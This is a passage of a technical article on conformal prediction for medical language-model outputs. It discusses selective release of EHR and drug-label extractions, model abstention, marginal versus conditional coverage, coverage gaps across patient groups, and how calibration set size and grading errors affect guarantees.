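Selective release suits medical records because a model can extract many separate facts from a document, and staff can check the uncertain ones. Kim, Foty and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data*, tested it on notes from about 10,000 visits to 898 clinical practices that used three record systems. One language model extracted medical terms, and a language model also judged whether the extractions were correct. The researchers set thresholds to limit the expected share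 of accepted extractions that were wrong. The range of practices makes this a more realistic test than exam questions, but the thresholds don't limit how many extractions staff would have to check.

Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, compared extraction from drug labels with extraction from chest X-ray reports. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, extracted 110,664 items such as drug names, conditions and side effects from 1,000 labels published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). GPT-5-mini checked the items against the labels and judged 97.7 percent fully correct. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick extracted findings and body parts from the X-ray reports, and the researchers compared the results with doctors' annotations.

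The published version reports that the systems withheld 9 to 13 percent of extractions and had coverage close to the target. When a system accepts or rejects individual items, coverage would normally mean the share of correct items that it accepts. Someone using the extracted data needs to know a different figure, the share of accepted items that are correct.

An earlier preprint by Shrestha and Kim limited errors among accepted items instead, and the systems often withheld far more:

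| Task and model | Allowed error | Withheld | Wrong among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects on drug labels, GPT-4.1 | 5% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Contraindications on drug labels, GPT-4.1 | 5% | 41.5% | 3.4% |
| Drug interactions on drug labels, GPT-4.1 | 5% | 59.8% | 5.2% |
| Use in children on drug labels, GPT-4.1 | 5% | 100% | none released |
| X-ray reports, Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
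| X-ray reports, GPT-4.1 | 10% | 59.3% | 12.4% |

In the X-ray reports, the error rate among released items exceeded the 10 percent limit for both models. This probably happened because the researchers used the loosest threshold whose observed error rate met the limit, with no margin for chance. In the preprint, they claim a guarantee for this rule, but it lacks the correction that such a guarantee needs. They also assigned individual items at random to the calibration or test half, so items from the same report could end up in both. Results might be worse on entirely new reports.

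A single threshold can meet an overall error limit while releasing a section with many errors, as the drug labels show. Across all sections, only 2.3 percent of items were wrong, so a common threshold with a 5 percent error limit released everything. But in the section on use in children, about a quarter of the items were wrong. That section supplied less than 2 percent of the items and about a fifth of the errors. When each section had its own threshold, the system withheld every item in the section on use in children.

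How much the method withholds depends on more than a model's accuracy. On the X-ray reports, about 80 percent of GPT-4.1's items and 85 percent of Llama's were correct, but at the 10 percent limit the method withheld three times as many of GPT-4.1's items as of Llama's. GPT-4.1's confidence was worse at separating correct items from wrong ones. At a 5 percent limit, the method withheld all of both models' items. It also needs token probabilities.

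### Models that may decline to answer

A simpler idea is to let the model decide when to abstain. Machcha and colleagues tested this by adding an "abstain" option to about 2,000 medical exam questions. They also had GPT-4.1-mini remove the most important detail from each question, the kind a clinician might lack early in a case.

Reviewers checked a sample of answers from the Qwen family of open models. They judged that a clinician should have abstained on 38 of the 49 questions with a missing detail (78 percent). The models abstained on only seven of the 49 (14 percent), and only five of those seven were among the 38.

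The basic prompt may have contributed to this result because it did little to encourage abstention. It told models that exactly one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort to choose it. The sample was also small, and newer models may do better. But across the full set of models, neither larger size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably improved abstention, and turning on Qwen's reasoning mode made abstention slightly rarer.

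Offering the option lengthened the prediction sets more than removing the key detail did. Machcha and colleagues interpret this as greater awareness of uncertainty. Part of the increase may come simply from having a fifth option, which takes some probability from the other four and allows a longer list.

A model's decision to abstain carries no guarantee on its own. However, a hospital can use the probability the model assigns to the "abstain" option as a score and set a threshold from graded cases. If that probability is low when a detail is missing, the hospital will have to withhold many good answers to catch the bad ones.

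### Can staff check the withheld cases?

None of these studies measured whether staff could handle the withheld cases, and Shrestha and Kim leave a test in clinical practice to future work. Based on their numbers, people would have to check about 7,200 of the 110,664 items with separate thresholds for each section of the drug labels. If each item took one minute, checking them would take roughly 120 hours for 1,000 labels, which seems manageable for a one-off project.

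The results for X-ray reports are much less promising. GPT-4.1 extracted about 30 items per report, and a person would have to check about 18 of them. Reading the whole report would probably be easier. The 12 released items would still include one or two errors on average. Llama would leave only about five items per report to check, but its 21 released items would include nearly three errors.

Withheld cases may also take longer than average to check, since they tend to be the ones that were difficult for the model. In the 1,000-note example, checking 400 doses at three minutes each would take 20 hours. A clinic that receives that many notes in a month could do this, but one that receives that many every day would need several extra staff. How clinicians behave when a system abstains also affects whether the checks catch errors.

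A hospital can set both a minimum share of cases that the system must release and a maximum error rate among the released cases. Without the minimum, a system can meet its error limit by withholding nearly everything, as Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certify or Refuse*. Their method either certifies that a system meets both requirements or refuses to certify it. They tested the method in 1,024 simulated settings where new cases differed from the graded ones. It certified 583 settings when it was given the exact difference, but only eight when it had to estimate the difference from data, as a hospital would.

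## What 90 percent coverage promises a patient

A patient sends a question to a hospital's system and gets back a list of two possible diagnoses, with a note that such lists have 90 percent coverage. This guarantee is weaker than a 90 percent chance that her list contains the right diagnosis, which is how she will probably read it.

### What the 90 percent counts

In symbols, the guarantee is

P(Yₙ₊₁ is in C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α

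Here Xₙ₊₁ is everything the model receives about the new patient, Yₙ₊₁ is the reference answer, and C is the procedure that turns the patient's information into a list. This is marginal coverage, an average over draws of the n graded cases and of the new patient. If a hospital repeatedly graded 99 fresh cases, computed a threshold, and made a list for one new patient each time, at least nine in ten of those lists would contain the reference answer in the long run. A real hospital computes its threshold only once, so its coverage rate may differ somewhat.

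The 90 percent therefore applies to a patient about whom we know only that she comes from the same population as the graded cases. Once she sees her list, its length can change the chance that it includes the right answer. For a four-option question, that chance is 100 percent if the list contains all four options and zero if it is empty. Her age or the subject of her question may change the chance too.

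Her reading would be correct if the system had conditional coverage, which fixes the patient's information at some value x:

P(Yₙ₊₁ is in C(Xₙ₊₁), given Xₙ₊₁ = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every x

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges have 95 percent marginal coverage, but they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to keep overall coverage at 95 percent.

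### How an average hides differences

Suppose a hospital's system answers 1,000 questions, of which 600 are easy and 400 are hard. Its lists contain the right answer for 98 percent of the easy questions (588) and 78 percent of the hard ones (312). The total is 900 of 1,000, which meets the 90 percent target exactly. But a patient with a hard question has a 22 percent chance of getting a list without the right answer, more than twice the advertised 10 percent.

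The average does put some limit on how badly a group can fare, and the limit depends on the group's size. With an overall error rate of 10 percent, even if every miss falls on one group,

error rate in the group ≤ 0.10 ÷ the group's share of all patients

When overall coverage is 90 percent, a group that makes up half the patients must have at least 80 percent coverage, and a group that makes up a fifth must have at least 50 percent. A group that makes up a tenth or less could have no coverage.

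Lists that include every option hide misses in the same way. If 300 of the 1,000 questions get such a list, those 300 lists always contain the correct answer. To reach 90 percent coverage overall, only 600 of the other 700 lists need to contain it, so coverage among those 700 can be as low as about 86 percent. Those 700 are also the only informative lists, because a list of every option rules nothing out.

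The effect is large in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, which tested two small open models. With a 90 percent target and temperature-scaled probabilities, one of them, Jais, listed every option on 67 percent of the Arabic questions. Overall coverage was 90.0 percent, so on the remaining third, where Jais ruled out at least one option, its lists contained the right answer only about 70 percent of the time.

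One-option lists, which look the most certain, were also right less often than the target. For Qwen, the better of the two models, the study reports these rates:

| Questions | Raw probabilities | Temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| Arabic | 70.8% | 78.1% |

A reader who relied on a single answer from Qwen to an Arabic question, labeled "90 percent," would have been wrong between two and three times in ten. However, LLaMA-13B's one-option lists roughly met the 90 percent target in most exam subjects, and those of some image classifiers exceed it.

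### Why no method can promise 90 percent to each patient

Researchers would prefer a method with conditional coverage, but no useful method can have it without assumptions about the patients. Lei and Wasserman proved this result, and Vovk (2012) later proved a version of it in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*.

The proof compares two worlds that a hospital can't tell apart. In the first, a patient called Anna writes a long message about her symptoms that nobody has sent before. The hospital's system, set up with 99 graded cases, would leave D, one of four possible diagnoses, off her list. The second world is identical except that D is always the correct diagnosis for patients whose messages match Anna's almost exactly.

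If such patients are one in a million, a calibration set of 99 has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one. The hospital would therefore almost always see the same graded cases in both worlds and give Anna the same list. In the second world, a 90 percent guarantee for every patient requires D to be on her list at least 90 percent of the time. Since the hospital doesn't know which world it is in, it has to include D just as often in the first. The same argument works for A, B and C. (Making the matching patients rarer still removes the small remaining difference between the worlds.)

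Each of the four diagnoses must therefore have at least a 90 percent chance of appearing on Anna's list, so the list must contain at least 3.6 of them on average. Random scores produce lists of the same average length. A program that ignores the patient and lists all four diagnoses nine times in ten, and none the rest of the time, has perfect conditional coverage. For numerical predictions, such as a change in blood pressure, the range must be infinitely wide on average.

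The argument holds only if each patient's description is so detailed that the same one has no real chance of coming up again. This is true of free text and most medical records. If the system knew only each patient's sex, the hospital could grade answers for many men and many women and give each sex its own guarantee.

The theorem also applies only to guarantees that hold for every conceivable population. A hospital could assume that patients with similar symptoms tend to have similar diagnoses, which rules out Anna's second world. With enough data, some methods then approach conditional coverage, but their guarantee depends on the assumption being true. The theorem doesn't show that coverage varies a lot between patients. A good model with a good score might come close to 90 percent for nearly everyone, but the hospital can't prove this from graded cases alone.

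Barber and colleagues asked whether a more modest promise was possible, such as 90 percent coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients, however the group is defined. A crude solution is for the hospital to set its overall target at 99 percent. Misses then affect at most 1 percent of patients, so even if they all fall within one tenth of the population, that group's error rate is 10 percent. This makes the lists much longer, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. The difficulty is that the promise must hold for every possible group, including bizarre ones that nobody would care about. If the hospital names a limited number of groups in advance, useful guarantees become possible.

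### Is the uncertainty "personalized"?

In a 2023 *Nature Medicine* commentary, Banerji and colleagues argued that clinical AI tools should show doctors how uncertain each prediction is. They wrote that developers usually aim for good accuracy over a whole population, although each patient is unique. They recommended conformal prediction as a way to produce "personalized measures of uncertainty."

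In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman uses this commentary to illustrate the first of four misconceptions she has found in medical papers. She agrees with the commentary's aim of bringing in a human expert when a prediction is uncertain, but objects that conformal prediction doesn't provide individual uncertainty in the sense it suggests.

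The list is "personalized" in that the software computes it from this patient's information, and a longer list usually reflects a harder case. But the 90 percent figure describes the procedure and is the same for everyone. Hullman told a commenter that people confuse using a case's information to build its list with having the stated coverage for that case.

The misconception still turns up despite her warning. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, correctly describe the population guarantee for a model that classifies skin lesions. But they add that the method also "provides a confidence bound for each patient" and call this useful for personalized medicine. The length of a patient's list may well be useful, but it doesn't bound the risk that the list is wrong for that patient.

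Two other misconceptions Hullman identifies concern changes between the graded cases and the new ones. Some papers describe the score as if it measured how unusual a patient is and therefore protected against such changes. Others present more advanced methods as if they could handle these changes without assuming anything about them.

The fourth is the opposite mistake of dismissing conformal prediction altogether because the basic version guarantees only average coverage. Other versions guarantee coverage for chosen groups or for each possible answer. The impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee for every individual, but critics sometimes write as if it ruled out these other guarantees too.

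### Groups for which the lists fall short

*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example from a language model. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether patients with acute kidney failure would die in hospital. The model read the notes from each patient's first 24 hours in intensive care and answered yes or no, 30 times per patient. The researchers averaged its token probabilities over the 30 runs to get the scores. The 1,354 records had equal numbers of deaths and survivors, and the researchers used half for calibration and half for testing.

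Overall coverage was 90.4 percent, just above the target of 90. But the lists contained the true outcome for 99.7 percent of the patients who died and only 81.1 percent of those who survived. A single threshold could not correct the model's bias toward predicting death. Without conformal prediction, the model had predicted death for nearly everyone, correctly identifying 93 percent of the deaths and 13 percent of the survivals.

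Survivors also had longer lists, averaging 1.80 outcomes compared with 1.54 for patients who died. A longer list therefore doesn't mean that a group has better coverage.

There are only two possible outcomes, so a list with both always includes the correct one, and 67 percent of the lists had both. The other 33 percent had one outcome, and about 29 percent of those were wrong. For patients who survived, more than nine in ten of the one-outcome lists contained "death".

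In practice the results would probably be worse, because the researchers had balanced the two groups, whereas only 19 percent of the 4,714 admissions they started with ended in death. If the coverage for each group stayed the same, overall coverage in that original population would be about 85 percent, and a list containing only "death" would be wrong more than 60 percent of the time. The model's bias has an upside, as Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues point out, since an early-warning system should rarely miss a patient who is going to die. But a doctor using the lists to discuss a patient's prospects with the family would need to know about the false alarms, which can't be seen from the overall coverage of 90.4 percent.

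Evidence on medical specialties is weaker. Testoni and Calixto broke down their results for three 70-billion-parameter models, again with a 90 percent target:

| Model | Overall coverage | Lowest specialty | Highest specialty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 91.0% (gastroenterology) | 96.5% (paediatrics) |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 86.2% (infectious diseases) | 92.4% (cardiology and paediatrics) |
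| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 83.3% (infectious diseases) | 89.7% (obstetrics and gynaecology) |

OpenBioLLM, a model trained further on medical text, may be another case of a good average hiding a weak group, but each specialty had only about 145 test questions. If true coverage were 90 percent, a sample of that size could easily show anything from 85 to 95 percent, so 86.2 could be chance. There is some evidence that the difference is real, because none of the model's 20 sampled answers was correct on 7.6 percent of the infectious disease questions, twice the share for all specialties. A list built from those samples couldn't include the right answer.

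In the Arabic and English study, coverage for Qwen's temperature-scaled lists ranged from 81 to 96 percent across English subjects and from 78 to 96 percent across Arabic ones. The lowest English figure, for microbiology, came from 74 questions and may be partly bad luck. The lowest Arabic figure, for surgery, came from 128 questions, and bad luck probably doesn't explain a result that far below 90 percent.

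Work on other kinds of models suggests which groups tend to get less coverage than promised. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained image classifiers to distinguish seven skin conditions and calibrated them with 500 images. Overall coverage matched the target almost exactly. Coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, the most common condition, and below it for all six other conditions, including melanoma. A hospital would want the reverse. The training data contain many more moles than melanomas, so the model fits moles better, and moles also dominate the calibration set.

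A 90 percent average could also hide low coverage for some groups of patients. Mehrtens and colleagues imagine a clinic where 95 percent of patients are white and 5 percent are black. If coverage were 92 percent for white patients and 62 percent for black patients, the average would still be just over 90 percent, because so few of the patients are black.

They also warn against using conformal prediction to identify reliable single answers when a test has only two outcomes, such as benign and malignant. Out of 100 cases, a system could reach 90 percent coverage with 80 correct single answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 lists containing both outcomes. It could also reach 90 percent with 90 lists containing both outcomes and 10 single answers, all wrong.

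In forecasts for Alzheimer's disease, coverage fell short most in groups with high genetic risk or more advanced disease. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined models that predict brain and memory measurements up to four years ahead, using data from about 1,060 people in two long-running studies. The models produce ranges instead of lists of answers, but the threshold works the same way. With one threshold for everyone, coverage in these groups averaged 6.1 percentage points below the target. Groups defined by sex, age, education or race were on target on average, although coverage for people aged 80 and over was about 5 points too low in one of the studies.

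Coverage was lower in the sicker groups because errors there were sometimes very large. A threshold that is above 90 percent of all patients' scores may be above only 82 percent of the sickest patients' scores. More data from the whole population wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same unsuitable threshold.

### Separate thresholds for groups and answers

The simplest fix is to give each group its own threshold. The hospital sorts its graded cases into easy and hard questions, using a rule it can also apply to new questions, and computes a separate threshold for each group. A new hard question is exchangeable with the graded hard questions, so the usual proof applies within that group. Vovk proved this for any division into categories that don't overlap.

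In the earlier example, coverage would rise from 78 to 90 percent for the hard questions, with longer lists, and fall from 98 to 90 percent for the easy ones, with shorter lists. Patients with easy questions would thus lose some protection. A hospital can avoid this by using whichever threshold is looser, the group's own or the one for everyone. Coverage for easy questions would then stay at 98 percent and overall coverage would rise to about 95 percent, but lists would be longer.

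Setting a separate threshold for each group of patients requires many graded cases. Dividing patients by sex, five age bands and four specialties makes 40 groups. At a 90 percent target, each group needs at least nine graded cases before the method can exclude anything. Having 99 in each group would take almost 4,000 cases in total. Cases from rare groups are the hardest to find. If one patient in 200 has a certain condition, a hospital would have to grade about 1,800 randomly chosen records to find nine patients who have it.

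When a group has too few cases, the correct procedure returns a list of everything. Zhong and colleagues instead used the largest score in the group, which gives a usable range but a lower coverage of n ÷ (n + 1). With four graded cases, that is 80 percent. As a result, separate thresholds often made things worse. For people with two copies of the APOE4 gene variant, which greatly raises the risk of Alzheimer's, coverage in one study fell from 96 to 58 percent, against a target of 95. With a single threshold, coverage was too low for 44 percent of the high-risk groups the researchers examined, and with separate ones it was too low for 71 percent. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 57 out of 68 combinations, which seems to count a failure of either method.)

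Zhong and colleagues dealt with the shortage by dividing the patients into ten parts, training ten models, and pooling each model's scores for the patients left out of its training. They also never set a group's threshold stricter than the one for all patients. These changes brought 91 percent of the high-risk groups up to the target. The ranges were typically 1.2 times as wide as with a single threshold for all patients, and 2.1 times as wide for patients in one study who scored above 4 on an 18-point scale of dementia severity. Pooling scores across models also lowers the formal guarantee from 90 percent to roughly 80, although measured coverage was close to 90.

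Instead of grouping patients by what the hospital knows about them, one can set a separate threshold for each possible answer. To decide whether melanoma belongs on a list, the software compares its score only with those of graded cases that really were melanoma. The resulting guarantee is

P(melanoma is on the list, given that the patient has melanoma) ≥ 1 − α

Like the sensitivity of a medical test, this guarantee applies to people who have the disease. A patient with melanoma on her list can't use it to work out how likely she is to have melanoma. But the hospital can use it to set a stricter target for dangerous diseases, such as 99 percent for melanoma compared with 90 percent for moles.

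In the intensive care study, separate thresholds for the two outcomes would raise coverage for survivors to about 90 percent by adding "survival" to many of the lists that contained only "death". Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues suggest this change but caution that it leaves fewer calibration cases for each outcome.

Calibrating separately for each answer can make the lists too long to use when there are many possible answers. At a 90 percent target, any answer with fewer than nine graded cases goes on every list. The Portuguese death certificates had 3,644 different codes, so a calibration set with only a few cases of each rare code would put hundreds or thousands of codes on every list. Separate calibration is pointless for exam questions, because the letters A to D have no medical meaning.

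### Groups that overlap

A patient may be over 80, have diabetes and speak Arabic, and separate guarantees for each of these groups don't guarantee coverage for patients who belong to all three. In one of the Alzheimer's studies, a single threshold with a 90 percent target gave only 64 percent coverage for people who had both the APOE4 variant and a score above 4 on the dementia scale. Setting thresholds by APOE4 status alone raised this to just 73 percent. A separate threshold for the combination helped more, but it was based on only about a dozen calibration cases.

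Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a method for overlapping groups. They start from another way of writing conditional coverage. It holds exactly when, for every function f of the patient's information,

E[ f(X) × (hit − (1 − α)) ] = 0

where "hit" is 1 if the list contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. No method can satisfy this for every f, but one can choose some functions and satisfy it for those. If f is always 1, the equation gives ordinary marginal coverage. If f is 1 for patients over 80 and 0 for everyone else, it gives the right coverage for patients over 80. A hospital can include one function for each group it cares about, whether or not the groups overlap.

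In practice, the threshold is a sum, for example a base of 0.82, plus 0.05 for patients over 80, minus 0.02 for patients with diabetes. Software picks these numbers so that about 90 percent of the graded scores in each group fall below their patients' thresholds. To keep the guarantee exact, the software includes the new patient in the calculation and works out which values of her unknown score would fall below her threshold.

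The basic version guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every group, and at most

1 − α + (number of groups) ÷ ((n + 1) × the group's share of patients)

Suppose a hospital names 20 groups, one of which makes up a tenth of its patients. With 9,999 graded cases and a 90 percent target, coverage for that group lies between 90 and 92 percent. With 999 cases, the upper limit is 110 percent, so the formula would allow lists that contain every possible answer. A second version of the method adds randomness and achieves exactly 90 percent in each group, but it could give two identical patients different lists.

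This method takes more computation than comparing scores with a fixed threshold. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that it requires solving an optimization problem, sometimes a computationally demanding one, for each new case. The method can also produce large sets. When Zhong and colleagues applied it to the Alzheimer's forecasts, it matched the coverage of their own repair, but its ranges for the clinically high-risk groups were up to 2.35 times as wide as those from a single threshold, compared with 1.48 times for their repair.

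*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to groups that depend on both the patient and the answer, such as people over 80 who have pneumonia. Its main version fits the thresholds once for all future cases, which saves computation. The published tests used income data and toxic online comments, so its performance on medical questions is unknown.

All of these methods guarantee coverage only for groups that someone has specified. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) reviews the field and still describes them as partial ways around the impossibility result.

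A hospital can at least search for groups it has overlooked. It can calculate coverage for many groups separately, but the results for small groups are unreliable. With 50 patients and a true coverage of 90 percent, the observed figure can easily be 82 or 98. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a second model to predict from a patient's information whether the list will contain the right answer. If coverage were 90 percent for everybody, no such model could beat a constant prediction of 90 percent on new cases. A model that does beat it has identified patients for whom coverage is higher or lower. If the model doesn't beat it, the hospital still can't conclude that coverage is the same for everybody, because a better model might have found a difference.

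### What the number leaves out

Even with perfect conditional coverage, a list that omits meningitis counts as one miss, the same as a list that omits a harmless rash. A hospital can partly address this by setting separate thresholds for dangerous diseases or by using conformal risk control, which lets it give each kind of error its own weight. A patient who is told only "90 percent coverage" can't know whether the hospital has done either.

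Coverage also doesn't indicate which answer on the list is most likely. If a list contains eczema and psoriasis, it would be wrong to give each a 45 percent chance, because one of them might be almost certain. The hospital could show the model's own probabilities next to the names, but a common reason for using conformal prediction is that these probabilities are unreliable. Conformal p-values don't solve the problem either. In the intensive care study, some wrong predictions had high p-values, so they looked as well supported as correct ones.

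Finally, the guarantee applies to one question at a time, and people who use a chatbot for their health ask many. If a patient asks ten independent questions, each with a 90 percent chance of a list that contains the right answer, the chance that all ten lists do is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

She should expect about one of the ten to miss, and she won't know which.

Questions from one patient are rarely independent. If they all concern the same illness, a model may get every list right or most of them wrong, depending on how well it handles that illness. The chance of ten good lists could then be well above 35 percent, but the misses would be concentrated on a few patients. A hospital that wants at least a 90 percent chance that all ten lists contain the right answer, however the misses are distributed, can set the target for each list at 99 percent. With 99 graded cases, the threshold would then be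 the highest score among them, and one badly misjudged case would make almost every list include almost everything.

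## Calibration data: how many cases, whose labels, and what happens when practice changes

A hospital usually grades one batch of cases, sets its threshold once, and then makes lists for thousands of patients. How close those lists come to 90 percent coverage depends on how many cases the hospital graded, how accurately it graded them, and how much its new patients resemble the old ones.

### One calibration set, many patients

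Marginal coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital sets its threshold from only one. If the graded cases in that set happened to be easy, the threshold is too strict, and every later patient has a lower chance of getting a list that contains the reference answer. Realized coverage is the share of future lists that contain the reference answer at the threshold the hospital uses.

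If the hospital has only ten graded cases and a 90 percent target, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. Realized coverage falls below 85 percent only if all ten scores are among the lowest 85 percent of scores for all patients. Each score has a 0.85 chance of being in that range, so the chance that all ten are is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. About one such hospital in five would therefore have coverage below 85 percent.

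Kladny and colleagues found almost exactly this rate with their classifier for colon tissue. They trained it on 10,000 images to recognize nine tissue types, then calibrated it repeatedly on small, separate batches. With batches of ten images, 19 percent of calibrations gave coverage below 85 percent, even though average coverage across all batches was above 90 percent.

The same reasoning works for any number of cases. Realized coverage is below some level c exactly when at least k of the n graded scores are among the lowest c of all patients' scores, where k is the rank of the threshold:

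P(realized coverage < c) = P(Binomial(n, c) ≥ k)

This makes realized coverage follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

realized coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

Coverage averages k ÷ (n + 1) across calibration sets, which is the marginal coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues give its variance as α(1 − α) ÷ (n + 2), so the standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is about 3 percentage points with 99 cases and 1 point with 999. These results require the cases to be independent, not just exchangeable. They also assume no two scores are equal, although ties can only raise coverage.

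| Graded cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 999 | 0.9 points | below 0.01% |

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the average of the coverage distribution across calibration sets. The lower tail of that distribution determines how often a hospital gets a calibration set that gives low coverage. With 99 cases, about 46 percent of calibration sets give coverage below a 90 percent target, usually by a few percentage points.

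Kladny and colleagues conclude that the usual guarantee can create a false sense of safety, because it applies to a clinic that recalibrates on fresh cases before each round of use, which they consider infeasible. They are right about very small calibration sets, but a few hundred cases remove most of the danger. Recalibrating every month on 99 new cases would be a poor remedy, since coverage for each month's patients would still depend on one small batch. As long as the patient population stays the same, the hospital does better to pool all its graded cases.

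### Guarantees for the threshold actually in use

A hospital can also require a stronger guarantee, such as 95 percent confidence that realized coverage is at least 90 percent. This requires a looser threshold, which can be calculated with the binomial formula above. With 99 graded cases, the threshold becomes the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which raises average coverage to 95 percent and makes the lists longer. With 999 cases, the threshold moves only from the 900th smallest score to about the 915th, so average coverage is about 91.5 percent.

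The stronger guarantee also needs more cases before the method can rule out any answers. For a 90 percent target, it needs at least 29 cases, compared with nine for the average guarantee. If the threshold is set at the highest of n calibration scores, the chance that it is too strict to reach 90 percent coverage is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at 29 cases. For a 99 percent target, the average guarantee needs at least 99 cases and the stronger one needs 299.

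Kladny and colleagues object that such guarantees become informative only with very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for common conditions, where a hospital could collect 999 cases, but fair for rare diseases and for small groups with their own thresholds. They exempt learn-then-test, which already accounts for chance variation in the calibration sample.

A hospital can choose the size of its calibration set by deciding how far coverage may deviate from its target. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives a criterion for the smallest set that keeps realized coverage within a chosen margin with a chosen probability. By a normal approximation, keeping coverage within 5 points of 90 percent with 95 percent probability requires about 140 cases. A margin of 2 points requires about 860, and a margin of 1 point about 3,500.

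Measured coverage varies even more than realized coverage because testing on a limited number of patients adds random variation. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that measured coverage follows a beta-binomial distribution, which combines both sources of chance. If a hospital calibrates on 99 cases and tests on another 100, the standard deviation of measured coverage is 4.2 percentage points. The hospital could measure anything from about 81 to 97 percent when nothing is wrong.

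### Whose answers count as correct

The guarantee concerns the reference answer, so it depends on who supplied that answer. In the medical experiment by Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions from MedLFQA and GPT-4o split the answers into claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged whether a reference text supported each claim. Only 201 of the roughly 4,850 questions in the source collections have gold-standard answers from physicians. For many of the others, a language model wrote the reference text.

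This test could reject a true claim because the reference text didn't mention it, or accept a false one because the reference text contained the same mistake or GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to recognize its own error. A 90 percent guarantee therefore means that in nine filtered answers out of ten, GPT-3.5-Turbo would find support for every remaining claim. The guarantee doesn't cover how often a doctor would agree, and that figure could differ widely, since automatic scores in the chest X-ray experiments bore no relation to radiologists' verdicts.

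Grading errors can make the threshold too loose or too strict. Suppose the hospital records the wrong reference answer for five of its 99 multiple-choice questions. If the errors are random, the model will have given most of these wrong answers a low probability, so their scores are among the highest. The 90th smallest of all 99 scores is then also the 90th smallest of the 94 scores from correctly recorded answers. The lists therefore contain the true answer about 95 percent of the time, which makes them longer than the hospital needs but no less safe.

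The outcome is worse if the graders and the model share a misconception. For those five questions, the recorded answer is then the model's own favourite, with a low score, while the true answer would have had one of the highest. The 90th smallest recorded score is only the 85th smallest true one, so the lists contain the true answer about 85 percent of the time. This is as bad as it can get with five errors, because

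coverage of the true answer ≥ coverage of the reference answer − share of wrong reference answers

*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) also distinguishes noisy labels from true labels, and notes that coverage of the noisy labels does not automatically extend to the true ones.

### Random and systematic grading errors

Errors in the calibration labels can make a filter stricter without raising the error rate. *IntroConformal* (2026) randomly flipped some of the true-or-false labels in the calibration set, then filtered claims by LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that describes pictures. With no labels flipped, the filter withheld 25 percent of the output and the measured error rate was 5.4 percent. With 5 percent flipped, it withheld 54 percent and the error rate fell to 1.2 percent. With 15 percent flipped, it withheld 77 percent and the error rate was close to zero.

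Claim filtering is so sensitive to label errors because a single wrong label can raise the threshold an answer needs. If 5 percent of labels flip at random, an answer with 20 true claims has only a 36 percent chance of keeping all its labels correct. Otherwise, at least one true claim, perhaps one with a high score, is labeled false, and the threshold has to rise to remove it. Random mistakes by tired graders would therefore reduce the amount of text a hospital keeps more than they would reduce safety.

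Language models used as judges don't make random mistakes, however. Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Verification*, filtered biographies by keeping claims on which several models agreed. GPT-4o labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia, and GPT-5.1 audited those labels as a second judge. Human annotators and GPT-5.1 agreed on 85 percent of 200 claims, but GPT-5.1 accepted nine of the 28 claims that the annotators considered unsupported.

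Rahali and colleagues acknowledge that when the judge accepts false claims, the threshold becomes too lenient, so the real share of error-free answers may be lower than reported. From the nine misses, they estimate that the calibration labels overlook about one unsupported claim in three. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o supplied those labels, while the comparison with people tested GPT-5.1. In a separate check, annotators confirmed 83 percent of 198 claims that the filter had kept, close to the 82 to 87 percent from the automatic labels, so the labels were about right on average. That average is less reassuring for a guarantee about whole answers, because a single overlooked claim can make an answer wrong.

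If a hospital knows how often its labels are wrong, it can correct the threshold without any clean data, according to *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025). In the simplest case, graders replace the true answer with a randomly chosen option in a share ε of cases. Then

share of recorded answers on the lists = (1 − ε) × coverage of the true answer + ε × average share of options listed

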